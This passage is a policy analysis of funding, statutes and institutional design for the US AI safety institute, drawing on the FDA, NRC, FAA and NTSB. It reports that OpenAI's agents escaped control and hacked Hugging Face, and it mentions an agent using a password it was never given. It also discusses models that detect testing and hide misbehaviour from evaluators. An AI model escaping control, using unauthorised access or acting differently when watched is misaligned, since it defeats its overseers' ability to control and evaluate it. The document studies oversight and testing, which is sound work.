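CAISI's appropriation was $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. The law for 2026 provided "up to" this amount from $55 million for AI research at NIST, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. In 2026 several people proposed more funding.

| Proposal | Yearly amount | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
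| President's budget request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Congress was still working on that year's spending bills in November |
| H.R. 9363, the bill to put CAISSI in statute | $20 million, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Passed committee unanimously in June, with no House vote by mid-September |
| Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | He withdrew it |

The president's request is the most surprising, because the same budget would have cut NIST deeply. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that CAISI's funding would have risen from $11 million to $28 million, which accounts for all of the proposed increase in NIST's AI spending. The administration justified the request mainly in terms of American "dominance over foreign competitors", and also cited threats from cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It did not mention misalignment, so the request is not evidence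 that the government was still worried about it.

H.R. 9363 would make CAISSI permanent in law, so a president could not abolish it alone. But the bill only authorises $20 million a year, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could vote less. OTA's statute, for example, is still law, though the office no longer exists. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the $20 million figure "insufficient" at the committee's meeting on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift a cap on how many technical experts CAISSI could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Transformer's sources gave a different reason for the lower figure, which was that a House rule kept the bill from authorising more than $20 million.

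The $100 million figure had already appeared in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan (2026) released in early June and later split into separate bills. All this came before the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped its control and hacked Hugging Face. The next day Obernolte told a House hearing that the attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" and that CAISI would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that it could use more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In January, Kratsios had supported putting CAISI into law but stressed its work on standards, whereas he was now talking about paying for experts to test models.

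The attack also shaped other legislation. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to independent reviews. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to the bill because of what had happened at Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

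This fits Downs and Weingast, since politicians became more attentive when the danger became visible. But the attack gave Obernolte a better argument for a figure he already supported, and it did not quickly bring funding. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists H.R. 9363 among 11 AI bills that had passed committee but not reached the House floor by 17 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its fiscal 2027 spending bills only on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. Part of the delay is due to the slow budget process, so it is too early to say that Congress has refused to pay.

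Alarm can also strengthen government testing without strengthening CAISI. On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require reviews of powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules, but the NSA would do the reviews. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, much as a drug company could under the 1938 law. The reviews would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but not necessarily whether it was misaligned.

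The White House accord of September 2026 gave another part of the work to private auditors. The companies that signed it agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as their designers intended, which is close to a test for misalignment. The administration has not said how it will check that the companies comply. CAISSI could supply the auditors with methods, or Congress could see less need for a public institute once private firms are doing the tests.

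The November elections improved the prospects for AI legislation, though not necessarily for this bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Data centres also raise worries about electricity bills, so the poll does not show how many of these voters cared about AI safety. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus that plans to investigate AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had drafted the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, was rewriting it and might proceed without him.

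Obernolte had hoped to combine the AI bills for a vote in December. H.R. 9363 and the other AI bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January. Supporters of H.R. 9363 would then have to start again in a House where the bill's Republican sponsor is in the minority. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee that approved the bill, has said she would have voted for the $100 million.

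## Which lessons carry over to AI institutes

If strong evidence showed by 2030 that alignment is easy, an AI institute would lose its founding reason, but it could still use some of the six things that helped the older agencies. Its staff could do technical work in-house and serve several groups of users largely on their own. They could also study precursor events, though most would involve misuse or ordinary malfunctions. Approval power, user fees and an outside investigator all require legislation. If Weingast is right that politicians attend to a danger only while voters do, a legislature is unlikely to grant these once public concern fades, so an institute's supporters should seek them earlier.

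### Work that would recur without alarm

Four kinds of work would come back every year even if nobody feared misalignment.

| Work | Who would keep asking for it | Skills it would preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Testing AI tools before government agencies buy them | Agencies, for as long as they buy AI | Routine testing, with little practice on the most advanced models |
| Measurement standards | Auditors, insurers and developers | Designing tests that measure what they claim to |
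| Misuse testing | Security agencies and developers | Drawing out a model's full abilities |
| Incident analysis | Regulators, insurers and customers | Tracing why a system misbehaved |

Misuse testing would do most to preserve the skills for finding misalignment, because both tasks require testers to discover what a model can do and to read long records of its reasoning. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of these records to learn how a model reached an answer. But misuse testing does not teach staff to spot a model that behaves well only because it has recognised the test. They could practise this on models deliberately trained to hide an aim.

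State laws may create demand for standards. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an Illinois law that requires large developers to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. Auditors will need agreed methods until Illinois repeals the law or Congress overrides it.

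It is less clear how often an institute would have to build new tests. The Institute for Progress expects a good set of tests to run for many years before it needs major changes. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft, reports that most benchmarks become useless within a few years because models come to answer nearly every question correctly. On one widely used set of multiple-choice questions, no model from before 2020 did much better than guessing, and by 2024 the best matched human experts. If this continues, testing will cost more than the Institute for Progress assumes, but staff will stay in practice because they will constantly be building new tests.

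The Institute for Progress estimates that the American institute needs $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, or $26 million for a minimal version. Its argument is based mainly on cyberattacks, biological weapons and competition with China, so most of it would still hold if evidence showed that alignment is easy. It also suggests that other agencies could buy evaluations from the institute, though only as a stopgap. Too much work for other agencies could crowd out the institute's own, as it did at the National Bureau of Standards.

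### A statutory duty to test

Congress could require the institute to test every sufficiently capable model before release, without giving it the power to block any. The Congressional Budget Office has a similar duty to estimate the cost of bills, and that duty helps explain why it survived when the Office of Technology Assessment did not. The current US arrangement, set by an executive order in June 2026, is looser. According to MeriTalk, the order lets developers offer the government up to 30 days of early access and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

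Opponents may object that compulsory testing gives the state too much control over which models people can use. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a memo from a centrist think tank, replies that the government can already block models in practice. A duty to test would at least give officials technical findings to consider before they blocked a model.

A testing requirement that doesn't let the institute block a release is only as strong as the institute's capacity to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a plan for compulsory pre-release testing in which a developer may release a model if the testers miss their deadline. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers release 24 models a year, each review occupies one team for 30 days, and the deadline is also 30 days. Two teams could just keep up if releases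 were evenly spaced, but if four models arrived in the same week, two would reach the public untested. Testing all four would take four teams, which would have no reviews to do for about half the year. Because idle teams look wasteful, the institute would need other work for them, such as practice on models with planted faults.

The law would also have to define what counts as a new model, since developers change their products constantly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) praises the FDA's solution for medical devices that contain AI. The agency and the company agree in advance on the limits of acceptable change, and only changes outside those limits need another review.

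Legislators should specify which dangers the tests must cover. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, for example, does not clearly include misalignment. If a statute did, an institute could not quietly stop testing for it. The institute could still run the same old test every year and report a pass, so the law should specify what the testers must find out and let them choose the method.

Private auditors could do some of the testing. One section of the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* would move the institute out of NIST and have it license and oversee such auditors, as Transformer explains. Kalkar and colleagues think a body that licenses auditors has a conflict of interest if it also conducts evaluations, so it should not do both. But the FAA became less able to judge Boeing's work as it did less work of its own. A reasonable compromise would be for the institute to repeat a random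 sample of the auditors' tests, which would keep its staff competent without making it compete with the firms it oversees. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five leading developers, the government might do all the testing faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

### Fees with an appropriations floor

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes an AI regulator that licenses developers and funds itself from their fees, and cites the FDA as a precedent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests a milder version, in which companies voluntarily pay into a fund that finances accredited auditors.

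A voluntary fee would be most likely to fail in a quiet period, when companies get little credit for paying it, so they would need some other benefit. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers under government supervision, and that certified developers get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would remain valuable even if alignment were easy, because misuse would continue. But the proposal would support private certifiers rather than a public institute. It might also weaken safeguards, since fear of lawsuits may be one reason developers guard against misuse.

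Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fund. Companies would pay in advance, a separate administrator would choose the evaluators, and part of the money would go into a protected reserve. These rules address a company's influence over its own evaluation, but they do less about the small number of companies.

Suppose that six developers share equally the $100 million a year that Obernolte has proposed for the American institute. Each pays

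$100 million ÷ 6 ≈ $16.7 million

which is less than 2 per cent of the $1 billion that *Certified Safe* expected a single large training run to cost by 2027. Developers could easily afford it. But if one of them merged with another or stopped building advanced models, the institute would lose a sixth of its budget. The NRC spreads its annual fee over more than 90 reactors, so one closure matters far less. The table assumes exactly 90 reactors paying equal fees.

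| Who pays | Budget lost if the largest payer leaves | Increase in the others' fees to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Six developers with equal shares | 17% | 20% |
| Six developers, one of which pays 40% | 40% | 67% |
| 90 reactors with equal shares | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The comparison makes the NRC look somewhat less dependent on individual payers than it is, because some companies own many reactors. Still, an AI institute would depend even more on the largest developers if it charged by size, which would be fairer to small ones. A reserve of $16.7 million would cover the loss of one of six equal payers for a year and give Congress time to adjust the fees, but it would not stop the six companies from lobbying together against the fees.

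Copying the FDA's appropriations floor, which stops industry fees if public funding falls too low, could give AI developers a reason to want an institute's funding cut. Drug companies have a reason to defend the FDA's public funding because they need its reviews. An AI developer that can release its model without a review would lose nothing if a cut stopped the fees. The floor therefore works only if developers need something from the institute, such as a completed review before they may release a model. Otherwise, the fees should continue regardless of how much Congress appropriates.

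A floor should also be set on the right measure. A minimum number of filled technical posts would have revealed the FDA's 2025 staff losses, which its minimum spending level did not.

### Separate pay rules and tours of duty

According to *Certified Safe*, about 15 per cent of Americans work in government, but only 9 per cent of those with doctorates and about 5 per cent of those with AI doctorates do. *Certified Safe* cites a 2020 survey in which AI researchers ranked government below universities and companies for career growth, colleagues and freedom to pursue their own research. Higher pay would not directly improve any of these, which is another argument for keeping interesting technical work inside an institute.

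Pay matters too. The Institute for Progress assumes an average technical salary of $195,200 in its estimate, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and would pay senior researchers more under existing exceptions. A Senate bill introduced in February 2026 would widen the government's power to hire AI experts and require audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The NRC left similar hiring powers unused, so Congress should also require an institute to report how it uses its own.

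Kratsios's "tours of duty" would bring in people with current knowledge, but with short tours, posts would spend much of the time vacant or held by someone still learning the job. If a new expert takes six months to become fully useful and filling a vacancy takes 148 days, the average at the NRC, a post has a fully useful occupant about 62 per cent of the time with two-year tours and 79 per cent with four-year tours. A fixed end date allows the institute to recruit a replacement early. If it never left a gap, the figures would rise to 75 and 88 per cent.

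Longer tours would leave some people's knowledge out of date, so it makes sense to combine permanent staff, who know how to design tests and work with other agencies, with visitors from companies and universities. The visitors may have divided loyalties, but a version of Japan's no-return rule barring them from going back to AI companies would deter most of the people an institute wants. The institute could instead keep visitors away from models made by their recent employers and let only permanent staff sign the final findings.

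### Incident reports and an outside investigator

The public record of AI failures depends heavily on what journalists cover. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports. If coverage declined, the database could add fewer cases even if failures were just as frequent. Mandatory reporting would let an institute tell a drop in failures from a drop in coverage.

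The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* would require large developers to report critical safety incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A later bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), begins its definition of such incidents with unauthorised access, modification and theft.

An AI institute that studied only critical incidents would have little to do in a calm decade. Aviation and nuclear regulators learned mainly from smaller events, such as a pilot misreading an approach or a generator failing to start. AI equivalents might include an agent using a password nobody had given it, or a dangerous answer that only the last of several filters caught. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a recommendation that developers decide beforehand which events they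 will report. This would prevent them from deciding after an embarrassing event that it did not count.

Companies will be reluctant to report minor events to a body that could embarrass or punish them. American aviation dealt with this by sending pilots' reports to NASA. A reporting system for AI could combine a legal duty to report serious incidents with a confidential channel for minor ones.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* suggests studying whether an enlarged American institute needs a reporting system and the power to demand evidence, as the NTSB has. That power would be essential, because the developer holds the records of what a model did. But the investigators should not work for the institute, because if the institute had tested a model and missed a fault, they would have to examine their own employer's mistake.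 The NTSB can criticise the FAA freely because the two do not share a parent department.

A separate investigator would be another small body to defend in quiet years. The Chemical Safety Board, which costs about $14 million a year, gives some idea of the expense and the political danger. An AI investigator would regularly have cases to investigate even if alignment were easy, since people would still misuse AI systems and connect them badly to other software. Its reports might also be the first sign that a new kind of model had made alignment difficult again.

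### An FDA or FAA for AI?

Approval power did most to keep older agencies relevant, but none of these designs gives it to an institute. *Certified Safe* proposes a regulator that would have it. A developer would need permission before training a model above some threshold of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the two sides would agree on experiments to show that the model met each one. The developer could release the model only after it passed.

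The proposal cites the FAA's safety record as grounds for confidence, with only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. The proposal was published in August 2024, less than six months before the collision near Washington. That collision did not result from a failure of aircraft certification, so it does not refute the proposal, but the 737 MAX crashes were partly due to such a failure.

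*An FDA for AI*, by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist behind the theory of agency reputation, gives a reason AI developers might behave better than Boeing did. As *Certified Safe* summarises the argument, drug companies constantly need approval for new products, so they have good reason to maintain a good relationship with the FDA. Aircraft makers seek approval for new designs much less often. AI developers would be in the same position as drug companies, because rivals overtake each model within about a year. This is plausible, but Chubu Electric gave Japan's nuclear regulator selected earthquake data even though it needed future approvals.

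Carpenter and Ezell also describe an "inapposite mapping" between AI and the well-defined risks and large samples that approval regulators usually deal with. If a fault appears at random in one conversation in 10,000, testing 30,000 conversations gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Unlike a drug, however, a model may be able to detect whether it is being tested. If it misbehaves only when it detects that it is not, more tests of the same kind will never reveal the fault.

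Drug approvals also cover particular uses, whereas people use the same AI model to write emails and to screen job applicants. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to a particular version in a particular setting. This is sensible, but a single model would then need many approvals. Carpenter and Ezell worry that a regulator might face too many firms to manage. *Certified Safe* replies that advanced models are too expensive for most firms, yet it also cites a forecast that the cost of training a model at the paper's threshold will fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. A regulator would have to keep raising the threshold to limit the number of firms, and might then miss smaller models that had become dangerous.

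*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which also takes the FAA, the FDA and the NRC as models, predicts that an AI approval scheme would be more flexible than theirs, with agencies writing the detailed rules. Writing those rules may be harder now than it was for the older agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and it argues for private auditors under public oversight instead.

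Narayanan and Kapoor object to licensing for a different reason. They think it would concentrate AI in a few companies, making society more vulnerable if one of them failed, while malicious users ignored the rules. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They expect organisations to give AI systems important tasks only after they have proved reliable in less important ones.

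Narayanan and Kapoor also want more technical expertise in government and mandatory reports of harmful events, because these would help however AI turns out. An institute without approval power can therefore attract support from people who doubt the reason it was founded. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, rejects their claim that controlling AI requires no technical breakthroughs, but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right. Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, sets out the drawbacks of restricting releases and acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in the alternatives.

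### Where the older agencies are a poor guide

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many concern weapons and treaties, while a newer group, which she finds fairly optimistic, studies domestic safety regulation. Its advice includes giving one outside body a clear mandate and deep technical expertise, and having private firms do some of the audits. Hatz also argues that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because it shows what will not work.

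The biggest difference is how fast AI changes. A reactor may run for decades with much the same design, so each safe year is some evidence that the next will be safe too. AI developers replace their models every few months, and evidence that today's training methods produce well-behaved models might not apply to the methods used in 2032. An institute therefore has a better reason than a nuclear regulator to keep checking after good results. It also has a harder job, because its tests and its staff's skills go out of date.

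AI developers are also few and rich. They can hire an institute's best people at any time, whereas the NRC's specialists had fewer places to go when utilities were closing reactors. They can also coordinate their lobbying more easily than the thousands of firms that use NIST's measurements. But most AI institutes cannot block a product from sale, so companies have less reason to attack them. In this respect NIST is a better guide to the institutes' future than the FDA or the NRC. Its history suggests that an institute could last a long time and remain useful while legislators neglect its upkeep.

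### Should an institute have a closing date?

If alignment is easy, some of an institute's work will be unnecessary, and the experts doing it could be more useful elsewhere. An institute's staff have an interest in finding dangers that justify their jobs. A fixed review date would force the institute's supporters to justify it again. It would also partly answer National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024), which complained that the American institute had no legislative authority and too little accountability. The closure of the Civil Aeronautics Board shows that Congress can close an agency sensibly if it first decides which functions to keep.

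Some proposals already contain such dates. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* would authorise $100 million a year for the institute for only three years, and its ban on certain state AI laws would also lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it, as Saxena reports. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a five-year authorisation for an enlarged institute, with a GAO review after three years and a separate National Academies study of its scientific work.

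The main counterargument is that lost expertise is slow to rebuild. The Government Accountability Office did not open a comparable office until 24 years after the Office of Technology Assessment closed. An approaching deadline can also drive staff away before anyone has decided to close an agency. Repeated threats to close the Chemical Safety Board, for example, have made it harder for the board to recruit. Representative Jay Obernolte also said it is unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk.

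This reply is weaker for AI than for nuclear power in one way. If skills go out of date within a few years, keeping today's experts for a decade preserves less than it would at the NRC, and a new institute might hire people with current skills from industry. But some knowledge would be harder to replace. *Certified Safe* points out that a regulator builds up confidential results from past tests and learns which firms it can trust. Replacing an institute would also mean losing its security clearances and working relationships with developers.

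A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that a core staff costs $20 million a year, rebuilding it would take three years, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that a new kind of model makes alignment hard again. Closing the institute is worthwhile only if three years without competent testers would cause less harm than

$20 million ÷ 0.02 = $1 billion

If the yearly chance is only 0.1 per cent, the figure rises to $20 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody has a sound basis for such probabilities, since there are no similar past events to count. People who favour closure can still use the calculation to see what they would have to believe.

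The Federation of American Scientists would eventually make an AI institute's core functions permanent and have Congress renew particular programmes periodically. The core could include measurement, misuse testing and a few misalignment specialists, while large alignment programmes would need renewal. Congress often fails to act on time. The FDA's fee programme can safely expire every five years because drug companies and patients insist on its renewal, but an AI institute without such allies could close merely because Congress was busy. Its core should therefore continue unless Congress votes to end it.

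Reviewers will need better evidence than a lack of disasters. They could ask how many planted faults an AI institute's testers found, which products developers changed because of its findings, and how long its technical posts stayed vacant. If the testers find most of the planted faults but no real misalignment over several generations of models, that would be good evidence for shrinking the alignment programme.
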